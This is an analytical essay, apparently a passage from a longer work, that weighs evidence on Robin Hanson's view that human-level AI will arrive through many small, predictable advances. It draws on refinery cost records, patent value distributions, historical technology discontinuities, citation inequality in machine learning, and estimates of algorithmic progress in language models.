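Hanson's first premise is that most of the value of innovation in technology generally lies in many small advances. He bases this on research into innovation. As an example, he described to AI Impacts a record of the best locomotive at each date since about 1800, measured by speed or energy efficiency. As he remembered it, performance rose fairly smoothly, and the biggest jumps made up a small part of the total rise. He named no source for the record, but economists have studied other industries closely enough to test the premise.

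### Improvements after the first plant opens

Hollander (1965), in *The Sources of Increased Efficiency*, tried to explain why rayon became cheaper to make. DuPont gave him free access to thirty years of detailed cost records from a number of its plants. He attributed a very high proportion of the rise in productivity to technical change. Economic historians mostly cite the book for its finding that minor technical changes together cut costs more than major ones did.

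Petroleum refining offers figures that anyone can recalculate. Refiners make much of their gasoline by cracking the large molecules in heavy oil into smaller ones. Enos (1962), in *Invention and Innovation in the Petroleum Refining Industry*, traced nine cracking processes that companies introduced between 1913 and 1950. He divided the history of each process into an alpha phase, from invention to the first commercial plant, and a beta phase of later improvement. For four of them, he estimated the inputs needed to make enough gasoline for 100,000 ton-miles of transport.

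| Process | Year | Labour (man-hours) | Raw material (thousand gallons) | Capital (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burton, first plant | 1913 | 56.0 | 13.6 | 65.5 |
| Burton, after improvement | 1922 | 9.1 | 8.4 | 50.6 |
| Tube and Tank, first plant | 1922 | 12.3 | 8.9 | 34.8 |
| Tube and Tank, after improvement | 1938 | 4.4 | 5.2 | 18.7 |
| Houdry, first plant | 1938 | 4.7 | 6.5 | 26.8 |
| Fluid, first plant | 1942 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 16.7 |
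| Fluid, after improvement | 1955 | 0.4 | 3.5 | 25.0 |

New processes often started out worse than the improved versions of the old ones. The first Tube and Tank plant needed a third more labour than Burton plants did by then. The first Houdry plant used more of all three inputs than the process it replaced, although it burned less fuel and made better gasoline. Only the Fluid process saved a lot of labour from the start, needing about a sixth as much as the first Houdry plant.

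Labour per unit of output fell 140-fold over the whole period. On a log scale, improvements within the Burton, Tube and Tank, and Fluid processes accounted for about 72% of that fall, and switching from one process to the next accounted for the rest. Improvements also accounted for nearly all of the saving in raw material and about half of the saving in capital. (Enos had no figures for improvements to the Houdry process between 1938 and 1942, so these calculations credit any such gains to the arrival of the Fluid process.) Enos himself concluded that improving a process (the beta phase) mattered as much economically as introducing it (the alpha phase).

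This supports Hanson, but less directly than it seems. Enos counted building larger plants and adopting advances from other industries as improvements. He also measured the combined gain from each period of improvement rather than the gain from each change. Labour in Burton plants fell by a factor of six in nine years, but one large change could account for much of that drop. His figures still show that most of the progress came after the events historians remember.

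Often only a specialist would notice the smaller changes, and sometimes even a specialist would miss them. Kline and Rosenberg, in *An Overview of Innovation*, give examples such as a harder metal in a machine part, or a new sequence of operations in a steel mill that avoids reheating the metal. Their main case is electric power generation, where productivity grew faster in the twentieth century than in almost any other industry. They found that slow improvements added up there, without any sudden major change in product or process.

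Garcia-Macia, Hsieh and Klenow, in *How Destructive Is Innovation?* (2019), looked for the same pattern across almost the whole American private economy from 1983 to 2013. They couldn't observe innovations directly, so they inferred them from changes in employment. A firm that takes a product away from a rival should grow sharply while the rival shrinks, whereas a firm that improves its own product should grow more modestly. Very large gains and losses of jobs were too rare for such takeovers to explain most growth. They concluded that most growth came from existing firms, and that improvements to their own products contributed more than displacing competitors did. This is only indirect evidence about the size of advances, because a firm can also make a dramatic improvement to its own product.

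### What patents are worth

Studies of patents and their profits mostly count against Hanson's premise. Scherer and Harhoff, in *Technology Policy for a World of Skew-Distributed Outcomes* (2000), compared eight data sets on the financial returns to inventions from firms and universities. The top 10% of inventions earned between 48% and 93% of the returns, depending on the data set. If "small" means outside the top 10%, small inventions earned most of the returns only at the very bottom of that range.

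The same two economists, with Katrin Vopel, asked the owners of German patents from 1977 what their patents had been worth. They included only patents kept in force for the full term, which left out most of the failures. Even so, the most valuable patents accounted for a large part of the total value. A lognormal distribution fitted the values best.

Silverberg and Verspagen (2007), in *The Size Distribution of Innovations Revisited*, agreed that the distributions look roughly lognormal overall, but found that the tails are heavier than a lognormal allows. They estimated tail exponents of about 0.6 to 1 for financial returns and about 3 to 5 for the number of times later patents cite an invention. These exponents imply that a few enormous successes dominate total financial returns but not total citations, so whether innovation looks lumpy can depend on which measure is used.

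Patent data exaggerate how concentrated the value of innovation is in at least two ways. They leave out the unpatented adjustments that Kline and Rosenberg describe, and adding those would lower the largest inventions' share of the total value. They also include many failures, because most American patents never lead to a commercial product. If nine patents in ten earned nothing, the top 10% would hold all the value even if every successful patent were worth the same amount. But failures can't explain a low tail exponent, because it depends only on how the largest values compare with each other.

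A patent's profits also depend on the size of its market. In *Measuring Technological Innovation over the Long Run* (2021), Kelly, Papanikolaou, Seru and Taddy avoided using prices by comparing the wording of American patents since 1840. A patent scores highly if its text differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones, which suggests that later inventions built on it. They called the highest-scoring patents breakthroughs and found that surges of them predict productivity growth, which is evidence that breakthroughs matter. But because they counted a fixed top share of patents as breakthroughs, their method can't establish how much of the growth came from the breakthroughs or from the improvements that followed.

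### Large inventions and the improvements that follow

The economic historian Joel Mokyr has an explanation that fits both the refinery and the patent figures. In *The Lever of Riches* (1990), he calls a radical new idea without clear precedent a macroinvention, and a small step that improves or adapts an existing technique a microinvention. He accepts that microinventions are far more numerous and account for most gains in productivity. But he thinks each kind depends on the other, and that without occasional macroinventions, improvements to existing techniques would run into diminishing returns and eventually stop.

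The Fluid process for refining petroleum used a bed of powdered catalyst that flowed like a liquid. An independent inventor, W. W. Odell, had applied for a patent on this idea in 1929. According to *Evaluation of Improvements in Petroleum Refining Technology*, the process was no more profitable than its competitors when it appeared in 1942. Engineers realized its potential over the next fifty years through many improvements, none of them equal to the original concept. Counted separately, the improvements account for nearly all the gains, but engineers could not have made them without the invention of the fluidized bed.

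The economy-wide figures could hide the same dependence. In *Education for Innovation*, Baumol (2005) explores the hypothesis that independent inventors and entrepreneurs supply a disproportionate share of breakthroughs, while large firms concentrate on incremental improvements. The early history of cracking fits this fairly well. Enos found that in almost all cases the inventors were close to the oil industry but didn't work for the major firms. So when an existing firm improves its own product, it may be building on an outsider's idea.

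If Mokyr is right, the share of progress from small steps doesn't settle how predictable the arrival date is. Suppose human-level AI needs one macroinvention, with a constant hazard rate and an average wait of 100 years, followed by ten improvements averaging ten years each. The total averages 200 years, as in the earlier examples. The chance of arrival within 50 years is about 0.2%, compared with 22% if a single discovery with the same 200-year average were enough. But the chance of waiting more than 400 years is about 5%, ten times the chance with ten equal steps.

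In this example, needing a macroinvention mostly makes long delays more likely. Early arrival stays unlikely because the improvements would take about a century even if someone made the discovery tomorrow. That reason no longer holds if the improvements go quickly, or if researchers have already made most of them while working on something else.

### Sudden jumps in performance

AI Impacts took the opposite approach and looked for technologies that had improved abruptly. Several contributors worked on the project from at least 2015 to 2019 (AI Impacts, *Historical Continuity of Progress*, 2019). Katja Grace's *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020) reports the results for 37 trends, including building height, the speed of Atlantic crossings and the temperature at which materials become superconducting.

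The researchers were looking for examples of jumps, so they didn't choose these trends at random. Discover reported that they offered between $50 and $500 for good examples. Grace therefore treats the frequency of jumps in the sample as, at best, an upper limit for technology in general.

The researchers measured each jump by how many years of progress it equalled at the earlier rate. They extended the past trend as a straight line or an exponential curve, whichever fitted better. They called a jump large if it equalled more than 100 years of progress. Grace called a large jump robust if, in her judgement, it also lay clearly outside any plausible continuation of the past trend.

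Ten events passed both tests:

- the Pyramid of Djoser, in about 2650 BC
- the *Great Eastern*, a steamship about five times as heavy as any before it
- the first transatlantic telegraph cable (1858)
- the second transatlantic telegraph cable (1866)
- the first non-stop transatlantic flight (1919)
- the George Washington Bridge
- nuclear weapons
- the Paris Gun, a German weapon of the First World War that fired shells 25 miles high
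- the first intercontinental ballistic missiles (1957)
- a ceramic that became superconducting at over 90 kelvin, when the record had been around 30 kelvin a year earlier

Another five events caused robust jumps of 10 to 100 years. A further 48 moved a trend ahead by at least ten years, but the earlier data were too noisy or sparse to support strong conclusions about them.

On average, large robust jumps accounted for 14% of the total progress in a trend, or 16% on a log scale. In the roughly one-third of trends with at least one such jump, they accounted for 38%. Most progress therefore came in other ways, even though the sample was chosen for its jumps. The two AI trends, in chess and image recognition, had no substantial jumps.

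Nuclear weapons are the best-known exception. The study compared explosives by their relative effectiveness, which is the number of kilograms of TNT needed to do the same job as one kilogram of the explosive. That figure rose from 0.5 to 2 over about a thousand years, then reached about 4,500 in 1945. Grace (2015) estimated that the jump equaled something like 6,000 years of earlier progress. An exponential trend gives nearly the same answer, because going from 0.5 to 2 is two doublings in a thousand years and going from 2 to 4,500 takes about eleven more. A linear trend would make the jump equal to three million years of progress.

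The assumed shape of the trend mattered even more for the *Great Eastern*. The ship was about 400 years ahead of the trend if ship size had been growing linearly or exponentially. But the size of British warships had been growing faster than exponentially, on a curve that would have reached infinity in the late 1860s, and the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that curve.

Grace lists several features that might explain the nuclear jump. Fission released a kind of energy that no earlier explosive had used, and a chain reaction needs a critical mass of material. By the time scientists understood that nuclear weapons were possible, they were worth a huge effort, and the Manhattan Project then spent about $23 billion in 2018 dollars. In the comments under *observed patterns around major technological advancements*, one reader objected to crediting the suddenness entirely to physics,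 since producing enough uranium and plutonium was also part of the achievement, but another reader disagreed.

The same weapons look very different when measured by cost. The researchers' estimates were uncertain, but they didn't show that nuclear explosives were clearly cheaper than conventional ones for the same effect, so destruction per dollar may not have jumped in 1945.

This pattern was common. When Grace included less certain jumps, trends in single features of a product, such as the size of a ship, had an average of 4.6 jumps each, while all other trends had 0.7. Builders can push one feature a long way if they are willing to sacrifice others. The Paris Gun reached a record height, but its shells carried little explosive and could only hit targets the size of a city. Kline and Rosenberg make a similar point about Concorde, which crossed the Atlantic in about half the time a Boeing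 747 took but used at least 15 times as much fuel per passenger mile. Human-level AI requires ability across nearly all intellectual work, so it is more like a product's overall performance than one of its features, which should make a jump less likely.

Some of the jumps were also foreseeable. Aircraft improved at a steady percentage rate after 1903, a pattern the *Handbook of the Economics of Innovation* calls "log-linear" in a passage quoted in Nintil's blog summary of the book. But they couldn't set a transatlantic record until one had the range to cross the ocean. By 1919 they were so much faster than ships that the first non-stop crossing averaged about four times the speed of the fastest liner. Ballistic missiles caused a similar jump, because a missile must reach several thousand miles an hour to coast across an ocean. Anyone plotting the speed and range of rockets could have predicted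 this jump in the speed of intercontinental attack, though not from the past speeds of such attacks.

Jumps often came with a lasting change of pace. In fourteen of the fifteen trends whose rate of progress changed sharply, at least one such change coincided with a jump. After the 1986 discovery of a new family of superconductors, for example, the record temperature rose from around 30 kelvin to around 125 by 1988. Grace describes this pattern as a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a forecaster who sees a jump in AI should add the gain from the jump and also expect faster progress afterwards.

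### From value to dates

These studies measure different things, and some of those things, such as profits from patents, don't bear directly on when a technology reaches a fixed level of performance. Kline and Rosenberg give the example of containerization, the shipping of goods in standard containers, which needed only simple changes to ships and docks but became one of the most significant improvements in transport productivity since the Second World War. We can learn very little from its value about how hard it was to achieve or how long it took to arrive.

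The refinery inputs and the locomotive records are more relevant because they track performance over time. AI Impacts' measure comes closest to what a forecaster needs because it is already expressed in years. Grace reads the 14% figure as the chance that a given level of progress arrives through a large robust jump. If human-level AI were a level picked at random from trends like these, the chance of it arriving that way would be about one in seven.

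A one in seven chance is too high to ignore, although the choice of trends probably inflates it. It doesn't mean that such a jump is likely soon. The average trend had about one large robust jump per thousand years, which implies about a 5% chance in any 50 years. The chance could be higher for a modern technology, because the average includes long stretches of ancient history and most of the jumps in the study came after 1800. The jump would also have to be big enough to take AI the rest of the way to human level.

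Hanson's summary of the research is therefore fair for how performance and costs improve, and the evidence from rayon, refining, electricity and AI Impacts' trends mostly agrees with it. It doesn't fit the research on what inventions earn, because a small minority of them often earns most of the total. Hanson states his premise in terms of value, but his argument about when human-level AI will arrive needs only the claim about performance, which has better support.

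Some direct evidence also bears on his third premise, that many small steps take a fairly predictable total time. Enos pointed out that turning an invention into a commercial product involves many separate activities, such as raising money, building a plant and finding customers. If these follow one another and their durations vary independently, the total times should cluster around an average in a bell curve. Enos tested this on 35 inventions, from the spinning jenny to nylon. The average interval between invention and first commercial use was 13.6 years, with a standard deviation of 16.3 years. Freon refrigerants took one year, and the fluorescent lamp took 79.

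That is a relative spread of 120%, wider than the 100% for a single discovery with a constant hazard rate. Much of it must reflect differences between the inventions, since a lamp and a refrigerant don't face the same obstacles, and Enos picked cases whose dates were easy to find. The intervals were more alike within petroleum refining, where the nine cracking processes took 5 to 24 years from the earliest invention he listed for each. Their relative spread was about 40%, roughly what six equal steps would produce. A forecaster who knew the refining industry could have given a useful range of dates for the next process, but not one who knew only that an invention existed and that many steps lay between it and the market.

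## What citation counts show

Hanson designed his March 2018 citation test to check his second premise, that AI follows the usual pattern of innovation. He assumed that bigger advances attract more citations, and predicted that recent citations in machine learning would not be much more concentrated than citations in most research fields throughout history.

Hanson made the proposal in response to Yudkowsky, who had asked on a podcast what would change Hanson's mind "short of the world actually ending". Hanson had earlier said that two very large advances in a row would. He now added "deviant citation lumpiness in recent ML research". He thought there was enough data to test even the narrower claim that only machine learning was lumpy, and only in the last five years.

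### One curve for many fields

Hanson took his benchmark from a review that Santo Fortunato and co-authors had published in *Science* that month. The underlying result came from *Universality of citation distributions*, which Radicchi, Fortunato and Castellano had published ten years earlier, in 2008. Raw citation counts differ greatly between fields. Among papers from 1999, one with 100 citations was about 50 times more common in developmental biology than in aerospace engineering. So the three physicists divided each paper's citations by the average for its field and year. An aerospace paper with 20 citations scores 3.5, because the average in that field was under six, while a developmental biology paper with 100 scores only 2.6.

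After this rescaling, the 14 fields in the study fell close to a single curve, roughly a lognormal with a log-variance of 1.3. But when Radicchi and colleagues fitted each field separately, the log-variance for 1999 ranged from 1.0 in microbiology to 1.8 in anesthesiology. In a lognormal distribution, the top 10% of papers would hold 39% of all citations at a log-variance of 1.0 and 52% at 1.8. Cybernetics, the only computing field, had a log-variance of 1.3, but its sample contained just 704 papers.

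Waltman, van Eck and van Raan (2011), in *Universality of citation distributions revisited*, checked 184 fields and included uncited papers, which the original study had excluded. If every field followed the same curve, about 10% of each field's papers should rank in the top tenth of all papers after rescaling. In 55 fields the share was below 9% or above 11%, while chance alone would have put only about 13 fields outside that range. The share was 7% in crystallography and 14% in the materials science of paper and wood. Many of the same fields also stood out among papers from 1994, so the differences weren't just noise. Excluding the uncited papers removed much, but not all, of the disagreement.

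Radicchi and Castellano, two of the original three physicists, later conceded in *A Reverse Engineering Approach to the Suppression of Citation Biases* (2012) that dividing by the average is not strictly correct, though it is a very good approximation. They found that the shape of each field's curve stays fairly stable over time. Highly cited papers are relatively rarer in agronomy than in software engineering, whose curve looks much like that of genetics.

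Hanson's benchmark is therefore real but approximate. A modest difference between machine learning and another field would be weak evidence of unusual breakthroughs in machine learning, since fields that nobody suspects of having them also differ from each other.

### How much the top papers hold

Hanson went further in 2019, when he told AI Impacts that citations are "not that lumpy" in any field because, he said, the few most-cited papers receive a relatively small fraction of all citations.

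Whether that is true depends on how many papers count as "few". On the fitted curve, the top 1% of papers hold about 12% of citations, but the top 10% hold 44%. Actual counts are similar. *Skewness of citation impact data and covariates of citation distributions* (Bornmann and Leydesdorff, 2016) quotes an earlier estimate that 9–10% of articles receive about 44% of citations. In its own data, the top 10% of articles from 2010 received nearly half. The share ranged from 40.6% in the agricultural sciences to 68.5% in the humanities, so it varied more by field than Hanson's term "field independent" suggests.

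If human-level AI came surprisingly early, it would have to come from an advance at the very top of the distribution. On the fitted lognormal, the top 0.1% of papers hold only 2.6% of citations, which supports Hanson's view. But the lognormal fits worst at the top. Eom and Fortunato (2011), in *Characterizing and Modeling Citation Dynamics*, found that a shifted power law described citations to physics papers better than a lognormal. *Universality of Citation Distributions for Academic Institutions and Journals* reports that the largest citation counts follow a power law rather than a lognormal.

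Citations in computer science have the same heavy tail. *The skewness of computer science* (Franceschet 2009) counted ten years of citations to about 18,000 papers from 1999, half from journals and half from conferences. The top 7% of journal papers received more than half of the citations to journal papers, and the top 3% of conference papers received more than half of those to conference papers. On the common curve, the top 13% receive half. Much of the gap comes from uncited papers, which made up 21% of the journal papers and 56% of the conference papers. If only papers with at least one citation are counted, the top shares become about 9% for journals and 7% for conferences. Some of the remaining gap could come from pooling subfields with different average citation rates.

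One conference paper received 2,707 citations, or 7% of the conference total. If citations had followed the common curve, the top paper would have received about 1%.

Franceschet fitted a power law to the most-cited 3% of conference papers and the most-cited 4% of journal papers. The tail exponents were about 1.4 for conference papers and 1.8 for journal papers, after subtracting one to match the convention used for the Pareto distribution above. If citations measured the size of advances and the conference tail continued indefinitely, the arrival date would be less predictable than Hanson's third premise assumes. Halving the date's relative spread would require about 12 times as many advances, instead of the usual four times.

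### Computer science since the deep-learning boom

Nobody seems to have published the test Hanson proposed. It would take machine-learning papers from a single year, count their citations over a fixed period, and check whether those citations are more or less concentrated than in other fields over the same period. The periods need to match because Waltman and colleagues found that fields differ much more in concentration after three years than after ten. Comparing recent machine-learning papers with a ten-year benchmark could therefore show a difference caused only by the mismatched periods.

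The closest available evidence uses the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every paper has the same number of citations and approaches 1 when a single paper has them all. *Has ACL Lost Its Crown?* (Ma, Yao and colleagues, 2025) calculates it for seven AI conferences, using 60,406 papers from 2014 to 2024. *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (Lu, Bao and colleagues, 2026) calculates it for computer science as a whole, using 7.2 million papers.

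| Papers | Source | Gini coefficient | Uncited papers included? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common lognormal curve | Calculated from a log-variance of 1.3 | 0.58 | No |
| Computer science journals, 1999 | Franceschet | 0.73 | Yes |
| Computer science conferences, 1999 | Franceschet | 0.88 | Yes |
| Seven AI conferences, 2014–2024 | Ma and colleagues | 0.6 to 0.8 | Yes |
| All computer science, before 2017 | Lu and colleagues | 0.60 | No |
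| All computer science, peak after 2017 | Lu and colleagues | 0.69 | No |

When uncited papers are counted, citations aren't obviously more unequal at the conferences than in the rest of science. Uncited papers raise the Gini coefficient, which makes the conference figures look high next to the common curve. Bornmann and Leydesdorff found that among articles from 1990, the top 10% received 57.6% of citations and the bottom half less than 10%, which implies a Gini coefficient of at least 0.6. Ma and colleagues also found no steady rise in inequality over the decade. At most of the conferences, citations were most evenly spread around 2019–2021 and then became more concentrated again. NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, was often among the most unequal.

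In the same study, however, citations at ICLR, another leading machine-learning conference, were spread more unevenly than on the common curve. The average paper had 230 citations and the median paper had 35, a ratio of 6.6, compared with 1.9 on the common curve. The comparison isn't fair because the ICLR figures combine papers from different years, and the older ones had up to ten years longer to collect citations. Repeating the calculation one year at a time would be a simple first step towards Hanson's test.

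The study by Lu and colleagues fits Hanson's prediction least well. They counted the citations that papers of all ages received in each calendar year. The Gini coefficient stayed at 0.60 until 2017, the year of the transformer paper, then rose to 0.69 before falling slightly. If the citations were lognormally distributed, the share going to the top 1% of papers would have risen from about 13% to about 19%.

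The rise in citation inequality is noticeable, and it came when people who believe in breakthroughs would expect it. But the study covers all of computer science, not just machine learning, and doesn't compare the rise with trends in other sciences. The mix of papers also changed, with AI growing from 40% of computer science papers in 2017 to over 55% in 2025. If AI papers collect more citations than other computer science papers, this shift could have changed the overall inequality even if citations within AI were no more concentrated than before. Lu and colleagues interpret the rise as researchers crowding into one approach. Crowding can follow a breakthrough, but its extent also depends on fashion, funding and how many people enter the field.

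### Do citations measure the size of an advance?

Even a perfect version of the test would rely on Hanson's assumption that lumpier progress produces lumpier citations. In his addendum, Hanson considers the objection that citations might follow an advance's rank within its field instead of its size. If so, the assumption would fail, because the best paper of the year would get about the same share of citations whether it was slightly better than the second-best or a thousand times better. Hanson wanted clear evidence that fields differ in lumpiness before accepting this objection.

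The strict version of this objection implies the same curve in every field, so the exceptions to the common curve count against it. A weaker version is harder to dismiss, because citations probably understate the largest advances. A later paper can cite the transformer paper only once, however much it relies on it. For patents, Silverberg and Verspagen found a gap in the same direction, with financial returns far more concentrated than citations. Hanson suggested in a second addendum that patent values might be more directly relevant than citations to papers, and asked whether those values were more unequal in AI than in other fields.

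A paper with many citations also tends to gain more, because researchers find papers through other papers' reference lists. The historian of science Derek de Solla Price called this cumulative advantage. It can make citation counts very unequal even among papers of equal merit. Eom and Fortunato reproduced the citation counts of physics papers with a model in which a paper gains citations in proportion to the sum of those it already has and an initial attractiveness that changes with time.

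This bias partly helps Hanson, because discoveries could be less lumpy than their citations, though it also weakens the link between citations and the size of an advance, which his test depends on. The model described in the *Science* review partly addresses this problem by including a "fitness" for each paper, meaning its own appeal to other scientists, as well as cumulative advantage. But appeal isn't the same as the size of an advance. *Beyond Content* (2025), a study of 17,942 papers from three machine-learning conferences, found that authors' positions in the network of collaborators helped predict a paper's citations. Adding these positions reduced the prediction error by only 2.4% to 4.8%, so they seem to be a minor influence once a model includes the paper's content.

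Some advances never appear in the citation record. A commenter on Overcoming Bias argued that companies have strong reasons to keep their most important software secret. Someone, apparently Hanson, replied that people who call recent progress lumpy base this on published results, so those results can also be used to test the claim. That argument works well for AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind described in a paper, but it is less convincing for later systems such as GPT-4, because OpenAI didn't disclose the model's architecture or training method in its 2023 report.

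Famous ideas can also lose citations because they are so well known that people stop citing the source. This is called obliteration by incorporation, and it makes the most successful ideas look smaller than they are. Lu and colleagues found that the transformer paper's share of citations peaked and then declined, even though most large language models still use the design. The same happened to the paper on AlexNet, the image-recognition network that started the deep-learning boom in 2012. Counting citations over a fixed period soon after publication would reduce the problem. Eom and Fortunato found that bursts of citations usually come within a few years of publication, before most ideas become textbook material.

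The most serious objection is that the common curve may reflect how people cite and have little to do with how discoveries vary in size. Another commenter on Overcoming Bias suggested that the curve is constant because nearly all citations come from one kind of institution, academia. But similar curves turn up outside academia. Radicchi and colleagues noted that votes for candidates in proportional elections, rescaled in a similar way, follow a lognormal with a log-variance of about 1.1. Néda, Varga and Biró found in *Science and Facebook* (2017) that share counts for Facebook posts fall on the same rescaled curve as citations, and suggested that the same growth process produces both.

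Hanson partly acknowledged this in the interview with AI Impacts, saying that lumpiness might vary between fields "in some more fundamental sense" and still look the same in citations. If so, a typical citation pattern in machine learning would be weak evidence that its progress is about as lumpy as that of other fields.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that machine learning is unusually lumpy, and an ordinary field has a 10% chance of looking unusual in citation data. If an unusually lumpy field would look unusual 90% of the time, an ordinary-looking result should lower their estimate to 10%. If citing habits hide most of the differences, and such a field would look unusual only 30% of the time, the same result should lower their estimate only to 44%. These percentages are invented, but the Facebook and election results make the second case more plausible than the first.

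Citation data also can't rule out a discovery that nobody has made yet. One commenter argued that AI's citations might look ordinary so far only because AI hasn't reached the point where it can greatly improve itself. The reply was that anyone who offers AlphaGo Zero as evidence of lumpiness is claiming that some such threshold has already been passed. This is a fair answer to Yudkowsky, who used AlphaGo Zero that way, but not to someone who accepts that AI's record is ordinary and expects the decisive breakthrough later.

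Citation counts therefore only slightly support Hanson's second premise. They do not clearly show that machine learning is far lumpier than other fields, but citations have become more concentrated since 2017, which leaves his prediction in doubt.

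## How large AI's own advances have been

Citations indicate the size of AI's advances only indirectly. A more direct measure is how much each advance changed a program's performance or the compute it needed. Hanson and Yudkowsky had little evidence of this kind when they argued about AlphaGo Zero, and they drew opposite conclusions from that single program.

### One extreme case

In remarks Hanson quoted in 2018, Yudkowsky stressed how fast AlphaGo Zero had improved without human knowledge of Go. Because it had improved through ordinary training rather than by redesigning itself, he thought something like foom might not require self-improvement.

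Hanson's comparison with earthquakes works because seismologists have records of many thousands of earthquakes, and the weight of one extreme case depends on how many ordinary cases came before it. Suppose a field has recorded 100 advances whose sizes fit a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 2. A new advance 100 times the size of the smallest would lower the best estimate of the exponent only to 1.85. The top 0.1% of advances would then hold an estimated 4.2% of the total, up from 3.2%. If the field had recorded only ten advances, the same event would lower the estimate to 1.15, and the top 0.1% would hold about 42%. (The estimate is the number of advances divided by the sum of the natural logarithms of their sizes, with the smallest size set to 1.)

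In the longer record, a second advance of that size would lower the estimate to 1.72, about as big a change as the first one caused. Hanson was still right to treat two in a row as much stronger evidence, because they would suggest that the distribution itself had changed. With an exponent of 2, the chance that any given advance is that large is 1 in 10,000, so the chance of two in succession is 1 in 100 million.

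DeepMind followed AlphaGo Zero with AlphaZero about a year later. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) estimated that AlphaZero reached AlphaGo Zero's level with an eighth of the compute. The paper also examined OpenAI Five, which plays the video game Dota 2. Two months after the program's match against the team OG, OpenAI retrained it from scratch, and it reached the same skill with a fifth of the compute. Some of that reduction came from training on the final version of the game throughout, instead of altering a partly trained network along the way. Gains of five and eight times are large for such short periods, but neither is the second earthquake that Hanson had in mind.

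AlphaGo Zero is better evidence on a different question, how much accumulated human knowledge a machine needs. Yudkowsky described Hanson as holding that progress has to be slow because AI must duplicate the work of human civilization. That turned out to be false in Go, but Go has exact rules and a program can easily play itself millions of times, which isn't true of most intellectual work. Later large language models learned mainly from text that people had written, so their success doesn't support the idea that AI can do without human knowledge. The speed of AlphaGo Zero's training is also weak evidence of how long the research behind it took, since a program can learn Go in days after a field has spent decades working out how to train it.

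### Records on benchmarks

*Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning* (Erdil and Sevilla, 2023) collects 1,552 improvements to the best known result on 435 benchmarks, which are standard tests that researchers use to compare AI systems. This is the kind of long record of AI advances that Hanson's reply requires, though it ends in November 2021.

They measured each improvement by the change in the log odds of an error. On this scale, cutting the error rate from 20% to 10% counts for about 0.8, and cutting it from 2% to 1% counts for about 0.7, so halving the errors is worth a similar amount on an easy test and a hard one. They then fitted a model in which the typical size of an improvement shrinks as a power of the number of improvements so far:

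typical size of the nth improvement ∝ n^(−0.57)

By the eighth improvement, the typical gain is about 30% of the first. In the model, each improvement's actual size is its typical size multiplied by a lognormal random factor.

The random factor, which is the part that bears on lumpiness, had a log-variance of about 1.16, close to the 1.3 that Radicchi and colleagues found for citations. At that variance, the top 1% of improvements, measured relative to the trend on their own benchmark, would hold about 11% of the total, and the top 10% about 42%. Citations and benchmark scores are very different measures, so the moderately skewed distribution in both gives Hanson some support.

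Erdil and Sevilla concluded that at most about one in fifty improvements is ten times the expected size. No benchmark in the data had more than 13 improvements, so most would have had none that large, but the whole collection could contain around 30. These outliers are smaller than they sound, because the expected size keeps falling. If the first improvement on a benchmark is worth 1 unit, the typical one is worth only about 0.135 after 55 improvements, so one ten times that size would be about as large as the first.

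The model was useful for forecasting. Erdil and Sevilla hid the last improvement on each of 254 benchmarks and tried to predict its size. The average error was 10.6%, compared with 16.9% for a forecast of no improvement. But a version in which improvements shrink exponentially did almost as well, with an error of 10.8%, so the data aren't enough to determine how gains diminish in the long run. About 2% of the errors were by a factor of 7.4 or more, as the lognormal assumption predicts, but the sample is too small to test that assumption for events that happen once in 10,000 times.

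If researchers made random attempts at a constant rate, records would soon become rare. A result in the top 10% of possible attempts takes about ten more attempts to beat, the next record takes about twenty, and on average the number of attempts needed grows by a factor of about 2.7 with each record. Erdil and Sevilla found instead that the gaps between records stayed roughly constant or lengthened slowly. Either the effort going into each benchmark was growing very fast, or each record made the next one easier to reach. Regular gaps are consistent with Hanson's third premise, that many small steps take a fairly predictable time.

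The benchmark data also don't show whether a new record came from a better method or a bigger computer. To measure how large the innovations themselves were, researchers have to hold compute constant.

### Measuring an innovation in compute

An innovation's compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which compute would have to grow to match its benefit without it. If a new method needs half as much compute as the old one to reach the same performance, its gain is 2. In principle these gains multiply, so researchers usually calculate shares of progress on a log scale.

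For language models, performance usually means loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text. Some of the loss is irreducible, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The rest, called the reducible loss, falls as models grow and train on more text. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, started from a standard formula for this:

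L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, E is its irreducible part, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable weights in the network) and D is the amount of training text. The other letters are fitted constants. Ho and colleagues assumed that better methods make a model behave as if N and D were multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the year of publication. They fitted the adjusted equation to results for more than 200 language models from 2012 to 2023.

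"Algorithmic progress in language models" found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. That compounds to a gain of about 22,000 times from 2014 to 2023, though the largest gain observed between actual models in the data was less than half that. Training compute grew about a million-fold over the same years, so on a log scale, slightly under two-thirds of the combined progress came from using more compute rather than from better methods.

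The model assumes a steady halving time, so the steadiness isn't strong evidence that progress came in small steps. Ho and colleagues also tried a version in which the pace could change once. When they placed the change at the start of 2017, the year the transformer was introduced, progress was much faster afterward than before. Placing it in other years made little difference. They didn't consider this good evidence of a lasting speedup because they had too little data to detect modest changes.

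### How much the transformer contributed

Ho and colleagues estimated the transformer's contribution by adding a term that lets transformers have a lower loss than other networks with the same number of parameters and amount of training data. People quote the result as about 7 times in some places and about 60 times in others, but the two figures come from different papers.

| Comparison | Source | Compute-equivalent gain |
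|---|---|---|
| Transformer against other language models, March 2024 version | Ho and colleagues | 7.2 (95% interval 3.3 to 45.7) |
| The same comparison, NeurIPS version | Ho and colleagues | 9.6 (90% interval 4.3 to 34.5) |
| Transformer against Seq2Seq, a translation system from 2014 | Hernandez and Brown | 61 |
| Transformer against Google's translation system of 2016 | Hernandez and Brown | 9 |

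The figure of 60 almost certainly comes from Hernandez and Brown. Ho and colleagues mention Hernandez and Brown's figure of 61 as an example, and the first version of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* credits a figure of 60 to Ho and colleagues. The 61 covers three years of progress, including everything researchers learned about translation between 2014 and 2017. The transformer's gain over a system only one year older was 9, close to what Ho and colleagues found by a completely different method.

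A gain of 7.2 is about 20% of the total on a log scale, and a gain of 9.6 is about 23%. Ho and colleagues describe this as nearly two years of progress in one step. That is a big contribution from one architecture, but more than three-quarters of the gains came from everything else.

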